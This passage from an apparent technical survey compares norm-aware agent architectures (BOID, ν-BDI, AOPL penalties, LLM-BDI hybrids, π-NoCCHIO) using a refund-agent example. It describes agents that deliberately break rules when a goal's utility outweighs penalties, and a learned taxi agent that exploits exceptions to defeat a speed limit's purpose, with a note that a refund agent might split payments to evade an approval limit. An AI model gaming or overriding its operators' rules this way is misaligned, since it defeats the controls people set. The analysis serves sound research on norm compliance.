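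Another objection is that BOID chooses goals before it looks for plans, so it can discard the goal set with the better plan. The social conference agent commits itself to a cheap, distant room without checking whether the taxi fares will cost more than the room saves. Broersen and colleagues offer a partial remedy, in which the selection component sends the planner the next best set if the planner finds no feasible plan for the chosen one. The remedy does not rule out a plan that is feasible but expensive. It also does not help an agent with a different priority for every rule, which has only one extension and so has no second set to try.

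### BOID*: reasoning back from purposes

Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2022), in *BOID\**, object that the original rules run forwards from facts, as in "a child is drowning, so the agent ought to help". In their view, obligations and desires are about a future that the agent wants to bring about, and reasoning with them should start from that future. BOID* therefore writes obligations and desires as backward rules of the form "in order to achieve a, do b". Rules for beliefs and intentions can run in either direction.

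The forward rules alone can mislead even a realistic agent. Pandžić and colleagues take an example from Thomason in which an agent wants decaffeinated coffee and believes that it can have some only if some is available. Written as a forward rule, the belief becomes "have decaf ↪ decaf available". The agent applies its desire, then the belief, and concludes without evidence that decaf is available. Ranking beliefs first does not prevent this, because no belief contradicts the conclusion. In BOID*, the agent reasons backwards from its desire to a condition that it has yet to confirm. It intends to have decaf if decaf is available, and acts on that intention only when it has grounds to believe that the condition holds.

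A BOID* agent first applies its forward rules for beliefs and existing intentions to get its provisional goals. In a separate deliberation stage, it then starts from basic purposes and follows chains of backward rules to the actions and conditions that each purpose would require. It rejects a chain if a required condition conflicts with its firm beliefs, and it prefers chains with higher priority. The agent uses the results to revise its intentions. It can add a new intention, possibly with a condition attached, delete one that has become infeasible, or lower the priority of one that a more important purpose has overridden.

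In the main example, an agent is on its way to a promised lunch with a friend when it comes across a drowning child. One chain runs from keeping promises to meeting the friend, and the other from saving life to helping the child. The agent ranks saving life above keeping promises, adopts the intention to help and sets the priority of the lunch to zero. The original BOID could reach the same decision by assigning a larger number to the obligation to help, but the number would have no explanation. BOID* attaches the ranking to the purposes, so a log could record that the agent broke its promise in order to save a life.

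For the refund agent, F1 might become "in order to limit losses, withhold large payments until a manager approves them", and O1 "in order to treat customers fairly, answer within 48 hours". An auditor could then see which purpose prevailed over the weekend. Somebody would still have to rank the purposes by entering numbers, just as the priority of life over promises is stipulated in the drowning example. Pandžić and colleagues plan to replace such numbers with meta-rules that state when one kind of attitude matters more than another. They work through their examples by hand and report no implementation.

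## Choosing plans under norms: the ν-BDI architecture

A BOID agent chooses its goals before it considers plans for reaching them. ν-BDI keeps the ordinary BDI cycle and applies norms later, when the agent picks a plan. The Greek letter ν stands for norms in the formal definitions, and the name puns on its rough similarity in sound to "new". Meneguzzi and colleagues published the full design in 2015. They objected that earlier norm-aware designs interfered with an agent's reasoning more than the norms required, for instance by withdrawing a whole plan when a norm ruled out only some uses of it.

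### Norms with numerical limits

In the four-part format described at the start, with the activation condition before the expiry condition, the two norms of the refund case could look like this:

```
⟨ F pay(C, X) ∘ {X > 200},  claim(C),  approved(C),  f1 ⟩
⟨ O answered(C),            claim(C),  overdue(C),   o1 ⟩
```

F marks a prohibition, O marks an obligation, and the small circle attaches a numerical limit. The limit lets one norm cover a payment of 201 euros as well as one of 20,000. Without it, the shop would have to forbid all payments or write a separate norm for every amount. The agent comes to believe overdue(C) 48 hours after claim C arrives.

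F1 concerns an act, while O1 concerns a state of affairs, answered(C), which becomes true whether the agent pays or refuses. Meneguzzi and colleagues allow both kinds of norm because the difference can matter. They point out that no law forbids being under the influence of opiates, but it is illegal to reach that state by taking heroin, though not by taking prescribed morphine. They leave out permissions for simplicity.

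### The life of a norm instance

The agent keeps its norms in the same store as its beliefs. After every change of belief it runs an update:

1. It creates any new norm instances, except where the expiry condition already holds or a matching instance exists.
2. It compares the existing instances with what has just happened. A forbidden act or state marks a prohibition as violated, and a required one marks an obligation as fulfilled.
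3. It removes every instance whose expiry condition now holds. If the agent never violated the prohibition, the update records it as fulfilled. If the agent never fulfilled the obligation, the update records it as violated.

When claim c17 arrives on Friday, the update creates two instances, f1.1 and o1.1. Suppose the agent then does nothing. On Sunday at 17:00 the belief overdue(c17) appears, and the update removes o1.1 and stores violated(o1.1). If the manager approves the payment on Monday, f1.1 expires without being violated and the update stores fulfilled(f1.1). The plain AgentSpeak agent would not have recorded the violation or the fulfilment.

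These marks are final. An agent cannot undo the violation of a prohibition by complying afterwards, and an obligation it has fulfilled cannot later count as violated. The program can therefore stop checking an instance once it is marked.

### Running a plan before adopting it

The agent simulates a plan to find out whether it would break a norm. It copies its beliefs, sets aside earlier violations and applies the plan's steps to the copy one at a time, updating the norms after each one. At the end it counts the violations and fulfilments. The agent needs a description of each action's effects, and in the simulation it assumes that every action succeeds.

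Meneguzzi and colleagues demonstrate this with their flood scenario. Area 1 is flooding, and the agent has a plan to isolate it, evacuate its people to another area and send in emergency services from a third. There are four areas, and the plan requires the area supplying emergency services to have a higher number than the one receiving evacuees, which leaves six options. The prohibition on evacuating people to unsafe areas applies, and the emergency services must come from a nearby area, here 2, 3 or 4. In the table, each option gets one point for each norm it fulfils and loses one for each norm it violates.

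| Evacuate to | Deploy from | Prohibition | Obligation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | violated | fulfilled | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | violated | fulfilled | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | violated | violated | −2 |
| 3 | 4 | fulfilled | fulfilled | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | fulfilled | violated | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | fulfilled | violated | 0 |

Area 2 becomes unsafe only when the agent isolates area 1, so the prohibition on evacuating people to area 2 comes into force partway through the plan. An agent that checked only the norms in force at the start would have missed it.

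These six scores are the only results in the paper. Meneguzzi and colleagues say that they tested the architecture on this hypothetical scenario and that the computation needed to reason about norms stays within reasonable bounds, but they give no running times and leave a detailed analysis to later work. The example is good evidence that the ranking works as intended, but very little evidence about speed. The agent simulates every option, and with 100 available areas instead of four, the same plan would have 4,950 options. Meneguzzi and colleagues suggest simulating shared steps only once.

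The simulation can also miss violations. An obligation counts as violated only if it expires during the simulated run, so a plan that ends before the deadline gets no penalty for leaving the obligation unmet. The formal definition includes the plans that serve subgoals, but the printed algorithm runs only the main plan's own action steps, so it would miss a forbidden payment inside a subgoal.

### Ranking plans and breaking norms on purpose

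The agent gives each option a score and adopts the one with the highest:

utility = base utility + (f × w_f) − (v × w_v)

The base utility is the value of reaching the goal by that plan, f and v are the numbers of fulfilments and violations, and w_f and w_v are their weights. The flood table uses a base utility of 0 and weights of 1.

The formula allows violations. If a goal is valuable enough, or if every plan for it breaks some norm, the agent goes ahead with the best plan it has. *Nu-BDI* (Meneguzzi, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2012), an earlier version, already proposed letting an agent violate norms selectively and step by step when it could not otherwise reach its goal. A designer who wants strict compliance can set the base utility and w_f to 0 and reject any plan with a negative score. A less strict option is to cap the number of violations.

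### Three plans for the refund claim

Suppose the refund agent has three plans for claim c17. It can pay 340 euros now, wait for the manager and then pay, or pay 200 euros now and refer the other 140 to the manager. The base utilities below are invented for a shop that values a quick and complete settlement. The fulfilment weight is 1.

| Plan | F1 | O1 | Base utility | Score if w_v = 1 | Score if w_v = 5 |
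|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay 340 now | violated | fulfilled | 3 | 3 | −1 |
| Wait, then pay 340 | fulfilled | violated | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Pay 200, refer 140 | still in force | fulfilled | 1 | 2 | 2 |

With a violation weight of 1, the agent pays the full amount and deliberately breaks F1, even though a compliant plan is available. With a weight of 5 it makes the part payment, which breaks neither norm. (F1 as written tests each payment separately, so two unapproved payments of 200 and 140 would also pass.)

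The score for waiting depends on how the programmer described the waiting step, because the simulation moves from action to action and has no clock. If the step's effects include overdue(c17), O1 expires during the simulated run and the violation counts. If the programmer forgot that effect, the plan appears to comply with both norms and scores 4, the highest in the table at either weight.

If nobody has written the part-payment plan, every plan that reaches the goal breaks one of the two norms. A refusal would satisfy both but would not get the customer any money. At a weight of 5, paying now scores −1 and waiting scores −2, so the agent makes the unauthorised payment. Many shops would prefer a late answer to an unauthorised payment, but they cannot encode that preference because the formula has one weight for all violations.

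Strict compliance works no better here. The agent would reject both plans because their scores are negative, and would then break O1 on Sunday by doing nothing. The method scores only plans, so it does not compare them with inaction.

An auditor who later reads the agent's memory would find violated(f1.1), which shows that the agent broke F1. The shop would also have to log the simulation to show that the agent expected to break it, because the algorithm passes on only the two totals and discards which norms each rejected plan would have broken.

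### Other ways to put norms into a BDI agent

Normative AgentSpeak(L), an earlier system by Meneguzzi and Luck (2009), changes the agent's plan library. When a prohibition comes into force, the agent suppresses the plans that would violate it, and when an obligation does, the agent adds plans to fulfil it. A norm must apply either to one very specific use of a plan or to all its uses, which Meneguzzi and colleagues later called a serious obstacle to adoption. For the refund agent, F1 would suppress either the payment of exactly 340 euros or every payment. An agent can ignore a norm, but once it has accepted one, it cannot decide to break it in a particular case.

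NoA, a normative architecture by Kollingbaum and Norman, focuses on norm adoption. Tufiş and Ganascia, in *Normative rational agents*, describe a NoA agent as having beliefs, plans and norms but reacting to events without the deliberation of a BDI agent. Before adopting a norm, the agent checks whether the norm is consistent with those it already has.

The similarly named n-BDI replaces yes-or-no beliefs with degrees between 0 and 1. In *Reasoning About Norms under Uncertainty in Dynamic Environments*, Criado, Argente and colleagues use the example of a firefighter who is obliged to abandon a rescue when it becomes too risky. Three experts rate the importance of this norm at 0.75, 0.2 and 0.8. The agent gives less weight to the expert who disagrees most with the others, and arrives at 0.64 instead of the plain average of 0.58. It believes to degree 0.5 that the rescue is risky, so it multiplies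 0.64 by 0.5 to give the norm instance a relevance of 0.32. A refund agent could treat doubtful evidence of damage in the same way. Meneguzzi and colleagues object that designers using MaNEA, a related design by some of the same researchers, would struggle to choose so many numbers, and that the numbers' combined effect may be unpredictable.

N-2APL, a language that Alechina, Dastani and Logan presented in *Programming norm-aware agents* (2012), handles deadlines such as O1's in more detail. An N-2APL agent commits to a set of plans that will achieve its most important goals and obligations on time while respecting its most important prohibitions. One important item outweighs any number of less important ones. Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues point out in *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents* that the agent has to know in advance how long each plan takes. This is difficult when a plan involves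 waiting for a manager's reply, because nobody can be sure how long that will take.

Winikoff and colleagues identify a different gap in ν-BDI, which can choose among plans but cannot add a step to one. A passenger who plans to take the train and learns that a ticket is compulsory should be able to insert "buy a ticket". In their design, each norm becomes a goal with alternative plans for conforming to it and for violating it, and the programmer links this goal to the place in the original plan where the extra step belongs. The agent then chooses by comparing descriptions of the consequences, such as "cost of the fine" and "loss of reputation", without adding them up into one number. The design runs on existing BDI platforms, including Jason, but the programmer still has to find the right place for each link before the agent starts.

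### Putting a price on violations

ν-BDI counts violations. Tummala and Inclezan (2025), in *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, price them rule by rule. They start from AOPL, a language in which a designer states what an agent is permitted or obliged to do, and add penalty statements to it. The penalty can depend on how badly the agent breaks the rule. In their driving example, exceeding a limit below 55 mph costs 1 point if the excess is less than 10 mph, 2 points from 10 to 19 mph and 3 points from 20 mph.

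A translator turns the rules into a program for answer set programming, in which the programmer describes what counts as a solution and a solver searches for one. The solver builds plans from individual actions, so nobody has to write a plan library. At each step of a candidate plan, it works out which rules apply and adds a penalty for each one the agent breaks. It also adds up how long the actions take. A human controller decides whether the situation is an emergency. If it is, the agent minimises time first and penalties second; otherwise it minimises penalties first.

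In one journey across a small street grid, the emergency plan takes 30 time units and incurs 15 penalty points, for driving past a "Do not enter" sign and for speeding on all four stretches of road. The ordinary plan follows a different route, stops for a school bus, and takes 67 time units with no penalty. The output lists the rule behind each penalty and the step at which the agent broke it, which gives more detail than the totals in ν-BDI.

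With penalties alone, an agent in a hurry could endanger a pedestrian to save time. Tummala and Inclezan therefore give rules that protect people a much higher penalty, such as 50 points, and forbid any plan that incurs it. This protects people only from the dangers those rules cover. In one emergency scenario, the agent stops for pedestrians at a crossing, whereas the agent in an earlier framework by Harders and Inclezan, which ignored norms in its risky mode, drove straight on. But the new agent approaches the crossing at 85 mph on a road with a limit of 25, because the penalty for speeding is at most 3 points and the agent puts time first in an emergency.

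Unlike Meneguzzi and colleagues, Tummala and Inclezan report running times, averaged over ten runs on a laptop-class processor. In a domain of nine rooms with locked doors and fires, their framework took less than half a second per scenario, against two to three and a half seconds for the earlier one. It was slower in the driving domain, where the test map has only fourteen locations. The first ten scenarios took about 3.6 to 5.5 seconds, and three with eleven possible speeds instead of six took 13 to 19 seconds. The earlier framework took less than 2 seconds on all of them. Much of the extra time goes into choosing speeds, which the earlier framework did little to optimise. A revised version that skips rules about physically impossible actions cut the hardest cases to between 4.5 and 6 seconds, which would be acceptable for a refund but not for steering a real car.

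Separate penalties for each norm would solve the refund agent's single-weight problem. The shop could set a penalty of 10 points for breaking F1 and 2 for breaking O1, and the agent would then wait for the manager if it had no part-payment plan. However, the framework does not support expiry deadlines, so the designer would have to rewrite O1 as a duty that applies at a particular time, such as the last hour before the deadline. Tummala and Inclezan use their three-point scale only as an illustration and expect specialists in ethics and the relevant field to set the real penalties.

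### When norms conflict

In ν-BDI, an obligation and a prohibition conflict if they apply to the same agent and the same act or state, and at least one value falls within the limits of both. This is a direct conflict, and a program can detect it by comparing the two norms. F1 and O1 are awkward to satisfy together, but they do not conflict under this definition because F1 is about payments and O1 is about answers.

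Suppose the shop adds a norm O2 that requires a goodwill payment of 150 to 300 euros. A payment of 250 euros falls within the limits of both O2 and F1, so the two norms conflict under the definition, even though the agent could satisfy both by paying 180 euros. The definition tests only whether the norms overlap. Satisfying both is impossible only if F1 forbids every payment that would fulfil O2, as it would if O2 required at least 250 euros.

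An indirect conflict arises through the effects of the available plans. Tufiş and Ganascia, building on NoA, test for it by checking every plan that would fulfil a new obligation. The obligation is strongly consistent with the existing norms if all those plans are acceptable, weakly consistent if at least one is, and strongly inconsistent if none is. Paying either 340 or 200 euros would fulfil O1, but only paying 340 would break F1, so O1 is weakly consistent with F1. If the agent's only plan were to pay in full, the two norms would be strongly inconsistent. Whether norms conflict indirectly therefore depends on the agent's plan library as well as on the norms themselves.

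Lawyers have long resolved conflicts between two norms by preferring the one from the higher authority (*lex superior*), the more recent one (*lex posterior*) or the more specific one (*lex specialis*). If O1 came from consumer law and F1 from the shop's own handbook, O1 would prevail under *lex superior*. A special rule for weekends would override F1 under *lex specialis*. These principles can conflict, for example when an old rule is specific and a new one is general, so a program that uses more than one needs a further rule for ranking them. It also needs the source and date of each norm, which the four-part format of ν-BDI does not store.

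In AOPL, a strict rule always overrides a conflicting rule that allows exceptions, and the designer can state a preference between two conflicting rules that both allow exceptions. If the designer states none, the program may have two solutions, one permitting the act and the other forbidding it, much as tied priorities in BOID produce two extensions. Tummala and Inclezan assume that the designer has already removed such ambiguities.

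A program can narrow the scope of the losing norm instead of cancelling it. Meneguzzi and colleagues point to a method by Vasconcelos, Kollingbaum and Norman that adjusts the norms' numerical limits until the norms no longer overlap. In the goodwill example, it could reduce O2's range to between 150 and 200 euros, or raise F1's threshold to 300. Either change leaves most of the narrowed norm intact, but the program still needs one of the principles above to decide which norm to narrow. When norms conflict, a ν-BDI agent leaves them unchanged and complies with whichever gives the higher utility.

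### Duties that arise from a violation

Some duties exist only because an agent has broken another one. A shop might require the agent to report any payment that it made in breach of F1. Philosophers call this a contrary-to-duty obligation, and the standard logic of obligation cannot represent it properly. Roderick Chisholm set out the problem in 1963. In a version for the refund agent, p stands for "the agent makes an unauthorised payment" and r for "the agent reports a breach":

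1. The agent ought not to make an unauthorised payment: O ¬p.
2. It ought to be that, if the agent makes no such payment, it reports no breach: O (¬p → ¬r).
3. If the agent makes such a payment, it ought to report a breach: p → O r.
4. The agent makes such a payment: p.

All four statements could easily be true of a real shop. But statements 1 and 2 imply O ¬r, and statements 3 and 4 imply O r, so the agent ought both to report and not to report. Standard deontic logic does not allow both, so the four statements are inconsistent in it.

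The problem arises because, in this logic, something is obligatory if it is true in every ideal situation. In an ideal situation the agent makes no unauthorised payments and has nothing to report, so the definition does not allow for a duty meant for a situation that is already less than ideal. Moving the "ought" in statement 3 to the front, as O (p → r), removes the contradiction but makes the statement trivial. Since p is false in every ideal situation, "if p, then anything" is true in all of them, and "if the agent makes an unauthorised payment, it ought to delete the log" would hold just as well.

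A norm with an activation condition avoids this, because the program tests the condition against what has actually happened. ν-BDI already records violations among the agent's beliefs, so the violation of F1 could activate the reporting duty. A duty not to report would apply only while there was no violation, so the two duties would never be in force together. Meneguzzi and colleagues mention this use of the records but leave developing it to later work.

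O1 needs a duty of this kind too. In ν-BDI an obligation disappears when it expires, so from Sunday at 17:00 the agent has a violation on record but no longer has a duty to answer the customer. The shop would have to add a norm that requires an answer as soon as possible once O1 has been broken, and that norm may need its own deadline and fallback. Winikoff and colleagues observe that the "or else" part of a norm, such as a fine for travelling without a ticket, is usually another norm that the agent could break, and that this chain of norms ends only where someone can impose the consequence by force.

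Repair duties can also distort the ranking of plans. With a base utility of 0 and equal weights, paying 340 euros at once scores 0 because one violation cancels one fulfilment. If the agent also reports the breach, it fulfils a second obligation and scores 1, the same as the part payment, which violates nothing. If it had another repair duty to fulfil, the plan with the violation would score higher than the part payment. Meneguzzi and colleagues suggest giving such duties only a small positive utility, which would require a separate weight for them. Tummala and Inclezan's framework avoids the problem because it penalises violations and does not reward compliance, so an agent cannot raise its score by creating a breach to repair.

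## Language models and learned policies inside norm-aware agents

The architectures described so far need their facts in symbolic form. A ν-BDI agent can apply F1 once its belief store contains the claim and the amount, but the customer sends an email and a photo. A language model is the obvious candidate for turning these into beliefs. It could also test whether a plan fits the situation, write new plans, choose the next intention or recognise that a norm applies. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) reports that researchers now propose dozens of such hybrids every year. Each of these uses makes the agent more flexible, but also less repeatable, slower or harder to inspect.

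### From messages to beliefs

Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando's *Let Me Talk to You!* describes ChatBDI, which lets people talk to Jason agents in ordinary language. It uses a language model and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together. ChatBDI converts each incoming sentence into the closest matching expression in the agent's code, which the usual interpreter then processes.

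This confines the uncertainty to the translation. Suppose a customer emails that the box arrived dented but the lamp still works. If the model turns this into damaged(c17), every later step follows correctly from a wrong belief. An auditor who has both the email and the belief can at least compare them.

A belief kept outside the model also persists across sessions. *Contemporary Agent Technology* points out that giving a language model a new fact in a prompt does not change what the model has stored. The fact affects only the current query or session, and retraining is slow and expensive.

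### Plans in plain English

Ichida, Meneguzzi and Cardoso (2024), in *BDI Agents in Natural Language Environments*, do without the translation. The beliefs of their agent, NatBDI, are English sentences. Its plans are also in English, within a fixed template. A refund plan could look like this:

```
IF your task is to settle the claim
CONSIDERING the item is damaged
  AND the amount is at most 200 euros
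THEN:
pay the customer
```

A language model trained for natural language inference tests whether the plan applies. Given two sentences, it predicts whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. NatBDI compares every condition in the plan with every belief, and the plan applies if each condition follows from at least one belief. Contradiction and "neither" both count as failure, so the agent treats an item it believes is intact like one it has no beliefs about. Because the test uses one belief at a time, it can miss a condition that follows only from two beliefs together, such as the amount of the claim and the current limit.

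When no plan applies, NatBDI uses a policy it learned through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards. The policy supplies one action at a time.

Ichida and colleagues built the agent and tested it in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of elementary school science. On an easy task, finding a non-living object and putting it in a container, the average score rose from 0.66 with the learned policy alone to 0.98 with 30 written plans. On a hard task, melting a substance, it rose from 0.03 to 0.67 with 13 plans. The plans drew on worked solutions supplied with the benchmark, so the agent had help that the policy lacked.

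The inference model made a large difference too. With the same 13 plans, the melting score was 0.67 with a model of 355 million parameters, 0.33 with one of 110 million and 0.23 with one of 22 million. On a standard inference test, the largest model was right 90.8% of the time and the smallest 82.2%. This difference in accuracy has a larger effect in the agent because it checks hundreds of sentence pairs, and one wrong answer can end a whole chain of subgoals.

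NatBDI has no norms. A designer could include F1's limit in a plan's conditions, as in the example above, but the check of whether 340 is at most 200 would then depend on a statistical classifier, which can make mistakes.

### Plans that a model writes

The refund agent has no plan for an absent manager. In *Exploiting GenAI for Plan Generation in BDI Agents*, Ciatto, Aguzzi and colleagues let an agent request a missing plan from a language model. The prompt lists the agent's goals, beliefs and available actions, and describes each in plain language. The model returns plans in a format an ordinary parser can read, and the agent adds them to its library. A generated plan may introduce new goals and beliefs, but it may use only actions the agent already has.

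That restriction does not make the plan compliant. The refund agent already has a payment action, so the model could write a plan that pays 340 euros without asking anyone. The agent would still need to check the plan against F1 before adopting it, or have a guard outside the model check the payment.

Ciatto and colleagues built a prototype agent and tested it on one task, reaching a home square on a grid with obstacles. They ran it five times with each of four models. The agent succeeded in every run with GPT-4.1, in 60% of runs with Claude 3.7, in 40% with DeepSeek V3 and in 20% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Five runs on a toy problem are too few to rank models, and newer models would probably do better. The more lasting result is that the same agent, with the same goal and model, could succeed in one run and fail in the next. Gemini wrote the most plans with variables in place of fixed values,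 which should make them reusable, yet it had the lowest success rate.

A request to a model can take several seconds. Ciatto and colleagues recommend suspending only the intention that needs the plan, so that the agent can keep reacting to other events. The delay hardly matters for a refund due in 48 hours, and it occurs only once per plan. A person can also read the plan before anyone relies on it. The interpreter chooses the next intention in every cycle, so if a model made that choice, every cycle would have to wait for it. The order of work could also vary between identical runs, and there would be no reusable rule to inspect.

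### A proposal for software teams

In *Towards autonomous normative multi-agent systems for Human-AI software engineering teams*, Dam, Mahala and colleagues (2025) call a language model from inside AgentSpeak plans. In one plan of their coding agent, the context condition queries the model to check whether a task is feasible, and the body prompts the model to write the code.

An error in the printed excerpt shows how the two kinds of condition differ. The agent stores its project's address as project_url, but the plan that needs the address looks for project_repo, so the plan could never run as printed. Anyone can find that mistake by reading the code, whereas reading the feasibility condition reveals only the question sent to the model.

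Dam and colleagues want norms to govern teams of such agents and human developers. Each norm is a data record naming two agents, a condition and a required result. One such norm requires the testing agent to check finished code for privacy leaks. An agent would reject or revise goals that break a norm, filter out plans that do, and monitor its own actions in case a compliant plan goes wrong. For example, if a misconfigured library recorded users' IP addresses, the monitor would have them redacted. A language model would also translate informal promises, such as a team leader's offer to review some code within 24 hours, into formal commitments.

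Dam and colleagues have implemented only the core of the single agent and leave the norm reasoning, the commitments and the evaluation to future work.

### Mental states as linked data

An ontology, in computing, is a formal vocabulary of kinds of things and the relations between them. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues, 2025) defines 22 classes and 71 relations for describing the contents of a BDI agent. It expresses facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as "belief B motivates desire D". A belief, desire or intention can have a justification and a period of validity. With a complete set of triples, an auditor could look up what the refund agent believed at noon on Saturday and which belief supported its intention to pay.

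Zuppiroli and colleagues connect the ontology to SEMAS, a rule-based agent platform, by a path from triples to beliefs and back:

1. A query retrieves the relevant triples from a database.
2. The program adds them to the agent's beliefs.
3. Rules fire when their conditions match, and they add or retract beliefs.
4. The program writes the results back to the database as triples.

The researchers built this path with an early version of the ontology. In their case study, agents used about 100,000 triples on Italian scholars and their co-authors to identify advantageous university affiliations. The study shows that the path works on real data, but it gives no figures for the quality of the recommendations. The loop uses no language model.

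In a separate experiment, Zuppiroli and colleagues gave GPT-4o nine tests of whether it could spot contradictions in everyday tasks, with and without the ontology in the prompt. In two of the tests, GPT-4o missed contradictions without the ontology but found them with it. One of these results is doubtful because the model's answer was that nobody can buy water filters while at work, and people often order things online from work. The researchers call the experiment a proof of feasibility and acknowledge that it does not separate the effect of the ontology from that of the prompt's wording.

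The ontology also deliberately allows an agent to hold incompatible intentions, leaving a separate reasoner to detect the conflict. For example, the refund agent could intend both to pay and to refuse claim c17 without violating the ontology.

### How well models recognise norms

A shop can write down F1 and O1, but many social norms exist only in people's habits. In *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026) tested whether models that accept both text and images can recognise such norms. The five norms they chose were knocking before entering a room, not littering, keeping one's place in a queue, being punctual and offering a seat to an elderly person. Each norm appeared in six versions of a short story. In two versions, someone obeys the norm and is either praised or not. In three, someone breaks it and gets no reaction, gentle advice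 or a scolding. In the sixth, a bystander scolds both the offender and the people who failed to object. The duty to object is a metanorm, a norm about how to respond when others break norms.

This gave 30 stories, which the researchers also turned into four-panel comic strips. For each story, the models answered eight questions, such as what the norm was, whether anyone broke it and whether anyone scolded the offender. The researchers judged the models against answers they had agreed on themselves. Two outsiders, who each checked one of the five norms, agreed with nearly all of those answers.

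| Model | Correct on text | Correct on images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.75% | 92.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 97.5% | 85.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 76.7% |
| Average of all five | 95.3% | 83.6% |

The other two models were Gemini 2.0 Flash and InternVL3. Metanorms were the hardest, with a median accuracy of 75% across text and images combined, compared with 95.8% for ordinary violations and 90.6% for compliance. Among the five everyday norms, offering a seat seemed hardest to recognise in the images, perhaps because the comic strips depicted it poorly.

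GPT-4o did best on stories and comics that it had generated itself. It still did best when Chowdhury and colleagues had another model redraw the littering scenes, but it may still have had an advantage on the text. All five models are well behind those now in use, so the order of difficulty is more likely than the scores to hold for newer models.

The test covers only the first step for a norm-aware agent. Its norms will have appeared many times in any model's training text, unlike a shop's 200-euro limit. The questions are also about what happened in a story, so the answers do not show what a model would do when two norms conflict, as F1 and O1 do over the weekend.

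### A learner with a symbolic judge

Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, leaves the choice of actions to a learner and the judgement of violations to a symbolic program. The system is called π-NoCCHIO, where π is the usual symbol for a learned policy. Its judge contains a model of each interested party, written as arguments and the attacks between them. In the main example the agent drives a taxi, and a norm forbids stopping on the road. If the taxi stops there anyway, the judge proceeds as follows:

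1. It extracts facts from the situation: the vehicle is a taxi, it has stopped on the road, and there is a car park nearby.
2. It collects the arguments that these facts support. The taxi company argues that taxis may stop on the road. The police argue that this exception lapses when there is parking nearby.
3. It accepts every argument that nothing attacks, rejects whatever those arguments attack, and repeats. The parking argument stands, so the taxi exception falls and the norm applies.
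4. It returns −1 for a violation. Otherwise it would return 0.

From many such verdicts, the agent learns to estimate how many violations each action will lead to. It separately learns how much reward to expect. When it acts, it keeps only the actions with the fewest expected violations and takes the most rewarding of those. In this example, a customer is waiting and the speed limit is 50 km/h:

| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
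|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The agent drives at 50 km/h. Unlike in ν-BDI, where a valuable enough goal can outweigh a violation, no reward can outweigh one here. For designers who find this too strict, Alcaraz also offers a version with a margin of tolerance.

Alcaraz built the system and tested it on a ten-by-ten grid. Training each agent for two million steps took about ten minutes. In the basic environment, the trained agent scored 77 out of a possible 79 without breaking a norm. On a modified map, an agent that was allowed one violation took a shortcut across the pavement and earned a higher reward.

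In another environment, time carried no penalty until the taxi had picked up a passenger. The agent then learned to wait for evening, when an exception for late passengers allowed it to speed. This broke no norm but defeated the purpose of the speed limit. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance, and proposes and tests ways to reduce it. A refund agent trained the same way might learn to split large payments to avoid F1.

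The judge is easy to inspect, but the learned estimates are not. After training, the agent can run without the judge, and Alcaraz suggests removing it to protect the parties' private information. Investigators could reconnect it after an accident to establish which norms applied and whether the agent broke them, but they would still not know why the agent expected its action to be acceptable. Changing a norm is also harder than in ν-BDI, where the shop could raise F1's limit by editing one record. A π-NoCCHIO agent would need retraining.

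### Is "belief" more than a label?

Supporters of these hybrids value the BDI frame because it helps people understand and control agents. *The Cognitive Hourglass* (Ricci, Mariani and colleagues, 2024) compares mental concepts to the narrow neck of an hourglass, with many applications above and many AI technologies below, so people can use the same terms whichever technology is in use. Agiollo and Omicini warn against "eliminativism", the view that such concepts become unnecessary once capable models are available. Ciatto and colleagues keep the AgentSpeak interpreter around their plan generator so that the agent's behaviour stays predictable and explainable.

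A sceptic can accept all this for hand-written agents and still object that, when a model supplies the content, "belief" is just the name of the field that holds its output. *Contemporary Agent Technology* reports a similar complaint about language model systems that borrow the vocabulary of multi-agent research without its substance. One of GPT-4o's outputs in the ontology experiment illustrates the objection. The model described an agent that receives a request for 250 dollars, forms a belief and a desire, and then intends to pay. The triples use the right vocabulary, but in them the intention triggers the process that created it.

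Changing a belief and watching the agent would help to show whether its decisions depend on its beliefs. Suppose a tester deletes damaged(c17) before the refund agent selects a plan, but leaves the customer's email in place. If the agent no longer pays, its decision depended on the belief. If it still pays because the model received the email as input, the belief did not determine the decision. Rewording the email without changing the beliefs should make no difference. An AgentSpeak interpreter that uses a model only for translation will pass both tests by design. An agent whose model receives the whole conversation and writes its "beliefs" alongside its decision may fail either test.

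Replacing the model tests the hourglass idea more directly, because if the idea is right, behaviour should stay much the same. NatBDI did badly on this test. Its melting score fell by about two thirds with the smallest inference model, but each error was a wrong yes-or-no answer about two readable sentences, so a person could find it.

These studies lack the comparison needed to tell whether the BDI frame improves decisions. Ichida and colleagues compared an agent that had written plans with a policy that had none. A fairer test would give a language model the same plans, written as ordinary instructions, without the BDI cycle. To test the claim about explanation, researchers could show people either the agent's beliefs and plans or a plain transcript, change one fact, and ask them to predict what the agent will do next.

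## How event-condition-action rules fire and interact

An event-condition-action (ECA) rule can check a norm without taking part in the agent's deliberation. A rule that stops unapproved payments works the same way whether a BDI plan, a language model or a person requested the payment, and it is short enough for a shop manager to read. Problems arise when several rules respond to the same events, because the result can depend on timing and order that the rules don't specify.

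### From production rules to active databases

ECA rules developed from production rules, which have only a condition and an action. A production system keeps its data in a working memory. In each cycle, it finds the rules whose conditions hold, chooses one and carries out its action. Testing every condition afresh in each cycle would take too long, so many engines use the Rete algorithm, which stores partial matches between cycles. For a rule about large claims without approval, the engine would keep a list of claims above 200 euros and update only the entries that a new fact affects. The stored matches take up memory, and the engine must also correct them when data is deleted.

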